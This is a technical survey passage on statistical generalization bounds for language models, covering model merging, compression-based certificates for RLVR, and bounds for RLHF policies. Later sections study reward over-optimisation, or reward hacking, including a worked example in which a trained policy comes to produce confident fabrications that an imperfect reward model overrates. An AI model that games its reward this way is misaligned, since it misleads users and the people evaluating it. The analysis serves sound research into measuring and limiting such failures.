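A developer who already has several fine-tuned versions of a model can avoid training an adapter at all. Model merging combines their weights. In the simplest version, task arithmetic, the merged weights are

$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j(\theta_j-\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base model and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ are the fine-tuned ones. Only the mixing weights $w_j$ depend on the new data. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, observed that the complexity term then involves only these few numbers, even if each source model has billions of parameters.

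They use a Gaussian prior over the mixing weights, centred on an equal mixture, and a Gaussian posterior centred on the learned mixture, both with variance 0.05. The KL term is therefore the squared distance between the two centres divided by 0.1, as in the formula for a Gaussian around pretrained weights. If three mixing weights each move by 0.3, the KL term is 2.7 nats. With 100 examples and 95% confidence, the simpler of their two bounds then gives a margin of 0.23. The margin would be 0.20 even if the weights didn't move, so most of it comes from the small sample.

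Kim and colleagues merged three variants of Mistral-7B, using 100 examples for each task in a set of reasoning tests. On a task that asks which of two sentences puts its adjectives in the natural order, the bound on the error was 35.7%, compared with 40.2% for the base model. They report non-vacuous bounds, meaning bounds below 100%, for all 15 tasks on which merging improved the model. Several of these bounds do not beat random guessing. For example, the bound was 58.4% on a yes-or-no task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point.

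This advantage quickly disappears as merging becomes more flexible. When Kim and colleagues gave every layer of an image model its own mixing weights, the bounds on five datasets rose to 100%. On the satellite photograph dataset, training the mixing weights to minimise the bound lowered it to 74.4%, and using half of the examples to set the prior lowered it to 48.3%.

These certificates apply to a system that draws new mixing weights from the posterior for every prediction, not to one fixed merged model. They also require that none of the source models was trained on the cases used in the bound, because those models are part of the decoder. This is difficult to check because public fine-tuned models often have incomplete records of their training data.

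### When the certified model is a substitute

A compression bound applies to the compressed model, so it is useful in practice if people deploy that model. Nobody would deploy the SubLoRA model, which could not write a sentence. But many users run language models with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and a developer can deploy an 80-bit adapter as easily as a large one. Compression does reduce performance. On the largest dataset of Lamb and colleagues, the compact adapters' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of ordinary LoRA. Most of this loss was present before rounding, so it came from training so few numbers. Zhu and colleagues' compressed students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

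If the developer certifies the compressed model but deploys the original, the differences between them matter, and average accuracy may hide those differences. In an experiment by Lotfi and colleagues, GPT-2 models learned either number sequences generated by simple rules or random sequences. As the researchers rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the regular ones. A certificate for a compressed model would therefore be poor evidence about whether the original repeats private text it has memorised.

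For a classifier, the developer can measure the gap. Whenever the deployed model is wrong, either the certified model is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$R(\text{deployed})\le R(\text{certified})+\Pr(\text{the two disagree}).$$

Estimating how often they disagree requires fresh prompts but no labels, which are usually the expensive part. About 15,000 prompts would be enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the certificate also has 95% confidence, the combined statement holds with at least 90% confidence.

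The same method is of little use for a model that writes text, because two models rarely produce identical responses, even when both responses are good. Someone would have to grade both models' responses to find out how often only the deployed one fails. But those grades would be enough to apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the deployed model, without compression.

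## Bounds for models trained on automatically checked answers

The compression bounds above do not apply directly to RLVR, because the model samples its own responses and their distribution changes with every update. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) identifies this changing distribution as a major obstacle to bounds for reinforcement learning. The union bound relies on scoring every candidate model on a single sample drawn in advance. Responses collected from one model can't serve as that sample, because they are not a sample of what another model would write.

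### Sampled text as a function of fixed noise

Fixing the randomness instead of the responses avoids this problem. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) did this for simulated control problems by drawing the simulator's random numbers once and reusing them for every policy, so that a policy's score on the sample became a deterministic function of the policy. Zhu and colleagues do the same for language models, using the Gumbel-max trick.

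At each step, a language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a number $\ell_v$, the logit, and picks $v$ with probability proportional to $e^{\ell_v/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) describes an equivalent procedure. Draw a uniform random number $u_v$ between 0 and 1 for every token, convert it to Gumbel noise $\xi_v=-\ln(-\ln u_v)$, and choose the token with the largest

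$$\frac{\ell_v}{\tau}+\xi_v.$$

The quantity $-\ln u_v$ is distributed like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, once per unit of time on average. The token with the largest sum also has the smallest $(-\ln u_v)\,e^{-\ell_v/\tau}$, which is distributed like the waiting time for an alarm with rate $e^{\ell_v/\tau}$. Among several independent alarms, the chance that a given one goes off first is its share of the total rate. That share equals the probability the model assigned to the token, so the probabilities come out the same.

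Suppose the random numbers are 0.5 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", which gives noise of 0.37 and 2.25. A model that puts 70% on "yes" and 30% on "no" adds the logarithms of these probabilities to the noise and gets 0.01 and 1.05, so it writes "no". If training raises "yes" to 90%, the sums become 0.26 and $-0.05$, and the model writes "yes" with the same noise.

With noise $\xi$ for every token at every position, the whole response is a fixed function $G(x,\xi;h)$ of the prompt, the noise and the model. The average reward on new prompts is then

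$$J(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[r\big(x,G(x,\xi;h)\big)\big],$$

where neither distribution depends on $h$. The model now affects only the score, as in supervised learning.

Wang and colleagues had used the same trick, but their main bound also required smoothness, meaning that a small change in the policy had to cause only a small change in the reward. Text lacks this property because one different token early in a solution can alter everything after it. They mentioned compression as a possible alternative but left open whether it would work. A compression bound doesn't require smoothness because it depends on the number of bits used to describe the model, not on how the reward varies between neighbouring models.

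Sharing the noise across candidates is largely a convenience. A union bound adds up failure probabilities regardless of how the failures are related, so the proof would also work if each candidate had its own independent noise.

### One error for prompts and one for responses

Let $\bar r(x;h)$ be model $h$'s average reward on prompt $x$ over infinitely many attempts. The average reward $\hat J(h)$, measured on $n$ prompts with $k$ responses to each, can overestimate $J(h)$ for two reasons. The prompts may be easier than usual, so that the average of $\bar r$ over them exceeds $J(h)$. The sampled responses may also score better than the model's long-run average on these prompts, so that $\hat J(h)$ exceeds the average of $\bar r$ over them. Zhu and colleagues call the first error extrinsic and the second intrinsic, and assign half of the allowance $\delta$ to each.

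For the prompts, they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the $n$ values of $\bar r$ and take a union over all models, weighted by code length. For the responses, they hold the prompts fixed and apply the inequality to all $nk$ rewards. These rewards have different means, because some prompts are harder than others, but Hoeffding's inequality needs only independence and a limited range. Adding the two margins gives their Theorem 1. If rewards lie in an interval of width $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ with a description of $C(h)$ bits satisfies

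$$J(h)\ge\hat J(h)-\Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2+2\ln C(h)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound is a lower limit because a reward, unlike a loss, is better when higher. Zhu and colleagues calculate it from new responses that the finished model writes to the prompts, not from the responses written during training. This avoids the complication that training responses come from earlier versions of the policy.

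With 64 responses per prompt, the response error adds one eighth to the prompt error. This addition is larger than necessary because the new responses are sampled after the model is chosen, so their error needs no union bound over models.

To save computation, Zhu and colleagues evaluate only a random 4,096 of the prompts and, as Lotfi and colleagues did for pretraining, add another Hoeffding term, which is 0.022 at 95% confidence. This term doesn't include a code length, provided the model is fixed before the subsample is drawn. But they tried ten degrees of rounding for each model and reported the tightest bound. If they compared all ten on the same subsample, the term should be 0.028.

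### A student that fits in a kilobyte

The theorem gives a stronger guarantee for a model that is accurate and has a short description. A companion post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), limits the description to a few kilobytes for 500,000 prompts and a penalty of 0.1. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model is more than 500 times larger than this limit.

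Zhu and colleagues meet the budget with a procedure they call Progressive RLVR, using Qwen3.5-4B as the base model throughout.

1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning, with a rank-64 LoRA adapter and no KL penalty. Each of 200 steps uses 64 prompts with 8 responses apiece.
2. They train a student by on-policy distillation. The student writes its own responses, and at every token the training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's adapter is the TinyLoRA of Morris and colleagues, with 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total.
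3. They round each number to one of five values and compress the result with an arithmetic code.

If the five values were equally common, encoding the numbers would take about 9,250 bits. For programming and general knowledge, over 80% of the numbers were rounded to a single value near zero, so encoding them took less than 4,000 bits. Storing the five values adds 80 bits, and recording which of the ten degrees of rounding was used adds another 4.

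The four sets of tasks all have answers that a program can check. The mathematics problems run from high-school level to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The programming tasks come with unit tests. The general-knowledge set combines questions on medicine, law, logic and other subjects. In Text-to-SQL, the model must turn a question into a database query, and may try out up to five rounds of queries before answering. The margins below follow from the published description lengths at 95% confidence:

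| Task | Prompts | Description (bits) | Prompt error | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.077 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.049 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.033 | 0.060 |

The totals match the published result that the bounds lie 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy. Zhu and colleagues give the prompt error as 7 to 8 points in all three smaller sets, but only the mathematics row matches that figure.

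In every domain the bound also exceeded the base model's accuracy, by between 9 and 51 points, which certifies that training improved the model on new problems of the same kind. These are the first non-vacuous bounds for RLVR on a model with billions of parameters.

How impressive the improvement is depends on the starting point. Zhu and colleagues give the base model's accuracy on Text-to-SQL as 4%, but the checker accepts only answers inside a prescribed pair of tags. A model that could write the query but left out the tags would score zero, so the certified gain may include a good deal of learning to follow the format, as in Gan and Isola's analysis of their noisy copies.

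The teacher has no useful bound of its own because its description was on average 14,796 times as long as the student's. A mathematics adapter with a description that much longer would have a prompt error of about 9, while accuracy can't exceed 1. Certifying the student instead loses some accuracy, which Zhu and colleagues put at 6 to 11 points for the three smaller sets, including the loss from rounding. For Text-to-SQL, the bound was only 8 points below the teacher's accuracy.

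### What each part of the procedure contributes

Zhu and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time. When they trained the TinyLoRA adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, the bound fell by 15% on average. They attribute the drop to the reward giving one mark for a whole response, while the teacher gives guidance at every token. In mathematics, distillation reached training rewards about 10% higher than direct training after the same number of steps. That comparison leaves out the steps spent on the teacher, so direct training might catch up if given an equal amount of computation.

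Replacing TinyLoRA with a rank-1 LoRA adapter made the bounds vacuous at every degree of rounding. With ordinary LoRA on a smaller base model, Qwen3.5-2B, the bounds were slightly better than random guessing but still below that model's accuracy before any training.

An intermediate amount of rounding worked best, because every variant lost too much accuracy with only two values per number, and the description grew faster than the accuracy improved with many. A sharper inequality than Hoeffding's, such as the one Lamb and colleagues use, would help mainly when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. At the Text-to-SQL student's accuracy of about 60%, it would tighten the bound by about a tenth of a percentage point.

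### Most of the prompts were never used for training

The formula uses the number of prompts in the whole corpus, but training used only a small part of them. The teacher trained for 200 steps on 64 prompts each, or 12,800 prompts, and the student had the same settings, so together they used at most 25,600 different prompts. That is 5.6% of the mathematics corpus and 1% of the Text-to-SQL corpus. The search over three learning rates might have used more if each run drew different prompts, but even three teachers and three students would have used at most 76,800, or 17% of the mathematics corpus.

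The theorem still holds, because it covers every describable model, whether training used all of the prompts or none. But the margins are small mainly because the corpus includes prompts that played no part in training. If it had contained only the 25,600 prompts that the final teacher and student could have seen, the same mathematics student would have had a prompt error of 0.32.

For such prompts a simpler bound is available. Take 4,096 unused prompts and average the 64 rewards on each. The averages are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have mean $J(h)$, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed model covers both kinds of error at once:

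$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times4096}}\approx0.019.$$

The compression bound's margin for the mathematics student is 0.109. Zhu and colleagues already had nearly all the data needed for the bound with the smaller margin. Training would have used about 230 of their 4,096 mathematics evaluation prompts, and dropping these would raise the smaller margin only to 0.020. This bound also would not require a compressed model, so it could be applied to the teacher, where it would give a guarantee roughly 15 to 20 points higher than the published one for the student.

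The compression bound still has advantages over a test on unused prompts. It would hold with the same margin if training had used every prompt in the corpus, which helps when checked problems are scarce, although scarcity also makes the margin large. The developer doesn't need a record of which prompts the training used. The developer can also train hundreds of students, compare them on the same prompts and keep the best. The only correction needed for this selection is the length of the chosen student's description, as long as the evaluation covers the full corpus or a fresh subsample.

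A change of 7,726 bits, spread over 25,600 prompts, is 0.3 bits per prompt, which is far too little to store the answers. Training must have taught the student something that applies across many problems, or brought out an ability the base model already had. A test score can show that a model works on new prompts, but not that so small a change was enough.

### What counts as a new problem

Both kinds of bound assume that the prompts are independent draws from the distribution of interest. The 2.5 million Text-to-SQL questions concern 16,583 databases, an average of about 150 questions per database. The number of questions is the right sample size for a guarantee about new questions on the same databases. A guarantee for databases absent from the training data would have to treat each database as one case, which would raise the prompt error from 0.033 to 0.41.

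The questions must also be new to the pretrained model. The general-knowledge set includes MMLU and ARC, public benchmarks released years before Qwen3.5 (February 2026). If the pretraining text contained their questions and answers, the measured accuracy overestimates accuracy on unseen questions, and neither the compression bound nor the simple test corrects for that.

A third limitation is that the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and a model may reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, studied two kinds of mathematical problem and found that RLVR can raise scores by strengthening superficial heuristics. If such a heuristic works equally well on new problems from the same source, the bound will be correct even though the model has not learned to reason. A bound on accuracy therefore gives no evidence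 about whether the written reasoning is sound or honest.

### Conversations and tool use

Many tasks take several turns, in which a model may run a query, read the result and try again. If the environment always responds in the same way to the same action, as a database or a set of unit tests normally does, the exchange is still a fixed function of the prompt and the model's noise, so Zhu and colleagues can use Theorem 1 unchanged. If the environment is random, they add its noise to the model's, provided the environment's noise doesn't depend on which model is being tested. They exclude live tools whose behaviour changes over time.

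This works because each prompt starts a fresh, independent episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning often uses one long stream of experience, in which each state depends on the last. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* gives a bound for that case that depends on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on the current one. It reports non-vacuous certificates for continuous control tasks, which are very different from language-model tasks.

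Recorded conversations are expensive, so developers may also train on synthetic ones, which vary in quality. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* gives each conversation $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and proves a PAC-Bayes bound for the weighted average. The quantity it bounds is the expected number of turns $T$ needed to complete a task, out of a maximum $H$. For weights fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

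$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le\sum_{i}w_iT_i+c\,H\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2/\delta)}{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}}+D,\qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here $T_i$ is the trained policy's expected number of turns on task $i$, $c$ is a constant, and $D$ is the most that switching from real tasks to the weighted mixture could change any policy's average. The prior $P$ is centred on the pretrained model.

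The effective sample size $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ measures how evenly the weight is spread. A thousand conversations with equal weights give $n_{\mathrm{eff}} = 1{,}000$. If ten of them share half the weight and the other 990 share the rest, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ drops to 40, and the middle term becomes five times as large. Concentrating weight on the conversations where the policy does well therefore lowers the first term but raises the middle one. Adding synthetic conversations can raise $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, at the risk of a larger $D$.

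The experiments are consistent with this. In one online-shopping task with little real data, a Llama model scored 0.24 when trained only on real conversations, 0.23 when unweighted synthetic conversations were added, and 0.40 with learned weights.

However, none of these results gives a computable guarantee for the trained policy. The theorem holds for fixed weights, but the training method learns the weights from the data, together with the policy. The term $D$ depends on the real task distribution and every policy in the class, so it cannot be computed from the sample. The $T_i$ are defined for the trained policy, but the recorded conversations came from other policies, so measuring the $T_i$ would require running the trained policy on every task, including the synthetic ones. The paper uses the bound to explain a trade-off and does not compute a numerical value for the bound.

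## Bounds for models trained on human preferences

RLVR scores responses with a fixed rule, whereas RLHF uses a reward model that may be wrong. Bounding the reward model's error rate is easy. Suppose a developer holds back 10,000 comparisons, each from a separate prompt, and the reward model picks the labeller's choice in 72% of them. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence that the reward model will pick the labeller's choice in at least 70.8% of new comparisons of the same kind.

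A bound on the reward model's error does not give a bound for the trained policy. The reward model is trained on comparisons between responses from the reference policy or something close to it. Training then moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, which can include ones that the reference policy would almost never have written and that no labeller has judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee an aligned policy. The typical failures are repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that the reward model scores highly but people rate poorly.

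### Over-optimisation

Researchers call this problem over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in a synthetic setting because using people would have required too many labels. They replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, trained other reward models on its choices, optimised policies against those models, and scored the results with the gold model. They optimised with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the policy and returns the one that the trained reward model scores highest.

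The gold score rose at first and then fell as the optimisation continued. For reinforcement learning, the gain over the initial policy followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. Differentiating puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain is back to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. By this formula, a policy that drifts to $e^2\approx7.4$ times the KL divergence of the peak has lost everything it gained.

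DPO trains no separate reward model but has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward and found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

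### Low reward error and high regret

The regret of a policy is how far its true reward falls below that of the best available policy. A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses is a confident fabrication, with a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. For every other response, both rewards are 0.5. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.032, and only about one random pair in 500 contains a fabrication. With $\beta=0.05$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant, so the probability of a fabrication relative to any other response grows by a factor of $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. Fabrications then make up 96% of the trained policy's responses. The average learned reward rises from 0.5 to 0.98, while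 the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low training error does not guarantee low regret. In the example, a stronger KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$ would reduce the fabrications to 13% of responses. A smaller error would help too. If only one response in a million were initially a fabrication, the share with $\beta=0.05$ would be 2%. A sufficiently small error is therefore harmless, but the threshold depends on the penalty and on how rare the misjudged responses are.

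Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a related theorem about unhackable rewards. A learned reward is unhackable if no policy change that raises it lowers the true reward. According to the restatement in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the only unhackable rewards on a sufficiently rich set of policies are trivial ones and those equivalent to the true reward. Other unhackable rewards usually exist on a finite set of policies, but that is no reason to think a reward model fitted to human choices is one of them.

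### The bound of Tang, Chen and He

These results show that a bound for RLHF needs a term for how far the policy has moved. Tang and colleagues supply one. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, both between 0 and 1, and let $\ell=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for a given response. The goal is to bound

$$J^*=\mathbb{E}\big[r^*-\beta\ell\big],$$

the RLHF objective with the true reward, averaged over new prompts and the policy's own responses. The developer measures $\hat J$ instead. This is the average of $\hat r-\beta\ell^\tau$ over $n$ fresh prompts with $k$ responses each, where $\ell^\tau$ is $\ell$ clipped to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. For a policy fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

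$$|\hat J-J^*|\le(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nk}}\right)+C\sqrt{L}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,0)\big].$$

The part with the square roots of $n$ and $nk$ is the sampling error, which comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality once to the prompts and once to the responses. The inequality applies only to bounded values, and $\ell$ is unbounded, so it is clipped. After clipping, each measured value lies in an interval of width $1+2\beta\tau$. With $\beta=0.05$ and $\tau=10$ this width is 2, so 1,000 prompts with four responses each give a sampling error of 0.14 at 95% confidence.

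Clipping also changes the objective. The last term accounts for this by averaging the amount by which $|\ell|$ exceeds the threshold. If 1% of responses have a log ratio of 30 and the rest stay within the threshold of 10, the KL-clipping error is $0.05\times0.01\times20=0.01$. A developer who only wants to know how good the responses are can leave the KL penalty out of the evaluation, whatever penalty the training used. This removes the clipping error and reduces the width to 1.

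The reward-shift error, $C\sqrt L$, is the term that matters most for alignment. Here $L$ is the mean squared error of the reward model on the distribution that supplied its training data, so $\sqrt L$ is the root-mean-square error from the example above. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. To derive the term, write $w$ for the probability of a prompt and response under the trained policy divided by their probability in the reward model's training distribution. An average over the policy's responses is then a weighted average over the training distribution, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

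$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\hat r-r^*]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(\hat r-r^*)]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{L}=C\sqrt L.$$

If training has not changed the policy, $w$ is 1 for every response and $C$ is 1. The inequality is tight when the error is proportional to $w$, meaning that the reward model overrates exactly the responses that training has made more probable. Optimisation tends to produce something like this worst case, because it favours responses that the reward model overrates.

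Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. If medical questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts and 50% of the prompts in use, and the two sets are otherwise alike, the prompt factor is 1.67. The response factor is the value for the worst prompt, so a policy that has changed drastically on one kind of question gets a large coefficient for all questions.

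Only the sampling error vanishes as the evaluation grows:

| Error | More evaluation prompts | More responses per prompt | More preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Shrinks | Shrinks only in part | No effect |
| Reward shift | No effect | No effect | Shrinks if the reward model improves, or if the labels cover the new policy's responses |
| KL clipping | No effect | No effect | No effect |

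The earlier sections of this report bound only the sampling error. With a million prompts, that error is negligible, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the other two terms.

### A worked example with best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a convenient test because its coverage coefficient has an exact formula. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by learned reward, and let $q$ be the share of them that score lower than a given response. If there are no ties, $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random response. The best of N responses has rank at most $q$ with probability $q^N$, so selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank $q$ by $w=Nq^{N-1}$. Then

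$$C^2=\int_0^1N^2q^{2N-2}\,dq=\frac{N^2}{2N-1},\qquad C=\frac{N}{\sqrt{2N-1}}.$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives an equivalent formula as an upper bound that also allows for ties, and shows that the KL divergence is at most $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. For a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the numbers without ties are:

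| N | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Allowed discrepancy in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.51 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.87 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 7.09 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 10.01 | 1.00 |

At N = 200 the bound is vacuous, because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The large figure for N = 100 reflects an error that can actually occur. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses have a true reward of 0 but get the highest score, 1, from the reward model, which is exact on the rest. Its root-mean-square error is then 0.1. Best-of-100 sampling returns one of these responses if the hundred include any, which happens 63% of the time, so the learned reward overstates the true one by 0.63 on average. Best-of-16 sampling returns one 15% of the time.

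The growth with N is also unavoidable in general. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), best-of-N sampling can have regret that grows like the reward error times $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, and $C$ grows like $\sqrt{N/2}$. This regret does not show up in the learned reward, which is higher for the best of 100 responses than for a single response from the reference policy 99% of the time.

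### What a developer cannot compute

The example assumed a reward error of 0.1, but in practice nobody knows the error, because it is the gap between the learned reward and the true reward, which nobody observes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise labels do not usually reveal it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even unlimited comparisons would determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an added constant.

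Direct ratings would help a little. If people rate responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and are right on average, the mean squared difference between their ratings and the learned reward equals $L$ plus the variance of the ratings' noise, so this difference is an upper limit on $L$. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would raise the estimate of $\sqrt L$ to at least 0.3, before multiplying by $C$. A developer who can pay for ratings would do better to have people rate the trained policy's own responses, which removes the shift.

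The coverage coefficient is partly measurable. For a given prompt, the square of the response factor equals the average of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the trained policy's responses, and the developer knows both probabilities if the labelled responses came from the reference policy. A few responses with enormous ratios can dominate this average, however, so a sample that misses them gives an estimate that is far too low. A simpler calculation already shows how large $C$ must be. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so

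$$C\ge e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

At a KL divergence of 10 nats, $C$ is at least 148, and limiting the reward-shift error to 0.1 would require a reward model with a root-mean-square error below 0.0007. The theorem can therefore give a useful guarantee only for policies within a few nats of the reference policy. Tang and colleagues report no experiments and do not compute their bound for any model.

### Covering every policy at once

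The bound above applies to a policy fixed before the evaluation. For a policy chosen using the evaluation data, Tang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes version. This version adds $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ to a slightly larger logarithm inside both square roots and averages the reward-shift and clipping errors over the posterior. They compute the KL term for a finite list of checkpoints, as described earlier, and for a model of training as a random diffusion.

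A statement about all policies at once must account for each policy generating its own responses. The proof in the paper's appendix averages an exponential of the sampling error over policies drawn from the prior, then applies Markov's inequality to the responses. It does not specify how one random draw determines every policy's responses, so it is unclear what the theorem's probability refers to.

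A developer who compares 20 checkpoints can easily close this gap by giving each one its own batch of responses, because the proof then works for the whole collection of batches. For an infinite set of policies, the fixed Gumbel noise used by Zhu and colleagues closes it by turning each policy's responses into a function of one shared sample.

### Rules for clipping and for spending a budget

Tang and colleagues derive some practical advice by minimising their bound. Write $\alpha$ for the sum of the two square roots in the sampling error. Raising the clipping threshold slightly increases the sampling error at a rate of $2\beta\alpha$ and lowers the clipping error at a rate of $\beta$ times the share of responses that are still clipped. The two balance when

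$$\Pr(|\ell|>\tau)=2\alpha.$$

With 1,000 prompts, four responses each and 95% confidence, the rule is to clip the most extreme 14% of log ratios. With 100,000 prompts, the share falls to 1.4%. If $2\alpha$ is 1 or more, as it is with 35 or fewer prompts and one response to each, the best threshold is zero, which means ignoring the measured KL penalty.

Choosing the threshold $\tau$ from the evaluation sample breaks the theorem's assumption that it was fixed beforehand, so Tang and colleagues call the procedure a heuristic. The rule also minimises the error of an evaluation, so it may not give the best threshold for training, where clipping affects which policy the developer ends up with.

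Their advice on budgets starts from the fact that extra responses cannot replace extra prompts. If every response costs the same and reading a prompt costs nothing, the best choice is one response per prompt. In practice, a model has to process a new prompt once, at a cost $c_{\text{prompt}}$, and can then write several responses at a cost $c_{\text{response}}$ each. The best number of responses is then

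$$k=\max\left\{1,\left(\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{response}}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}.$$

This gives four responses for a long document with a one-line answer, where reading takes eight times the resources of writing, and one response for a short question with a long answer.

This formula uses only the range of the scores. If the developer can estimate their variances, Tang and colleagues recommend

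$$k\approx\max\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{response}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}}\right\},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{response}}$ is the variance among responses to the same prompt and $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ the variance of the average score between prompts. Several responses are therefore worthwhile when a model's answers to one prompt vary a lot in quality. For preference labels they give no formula, only the advice to collect labels on responses close to those of the current policy once sampling is no longer the main source of error.

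### How much reward a KL divergence allows

The KL divergence also limits how much reward a policy can gain. Mroueh assumes that the reward of the reference policy's responses is sub-Gaussian with width $\sigma$, which means that extreme values are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution of that width, in a precise sense. Then every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

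The proof uses the same inequality that Catoni's bound used to move from prior to posterior, but applies it to responses instead of models. This limits the gain to $\mathrm{KL}/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t>0$, and minimising over $t$ gives the result. No algorithm can exceed this limit. For best-of-16 sampling, the limit is $1.92\sigma$, and the actual gain with Gaussian rewards is $1.77\sigma$.

This inequality gives an upper bound on how good the policy can be, whereas a safety claim needs a lower bound. But it also applies to the reward model's error. If that error averages zero under the reference policy and is sub-Gaussian with width 0.1, best-of-100 sampling can produce a discrepancy of at most 0.27, compared with the 0.71 that the coverage coefficient allows. The improvement depends on the assumption that large errors are very rare. In the example where the reward model overrates 1% of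 responses by a full point, the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 but a sub-Gaussian width of 0.33, so the inequality gives a bound of 0.89, which is worse than 0.71. A finite sample of comparisons cannot rule out such rare, large errors.

Mroueh also considers a reward model whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible response. Under best-of-N sampling, the gains in true and learned reward then differ by less than $2\varepsilon$, however large N is. The problem therefore comes from knowing only the average error. Mroueh assumes that overestimation grows at least in proportion to a KL divergence to account for the downturn in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. This assumption describes over-optimisation more than it explains it.

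Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper limit on the gain with an exact value. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the RLHF solution gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Averaging this under each policy and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big).$$

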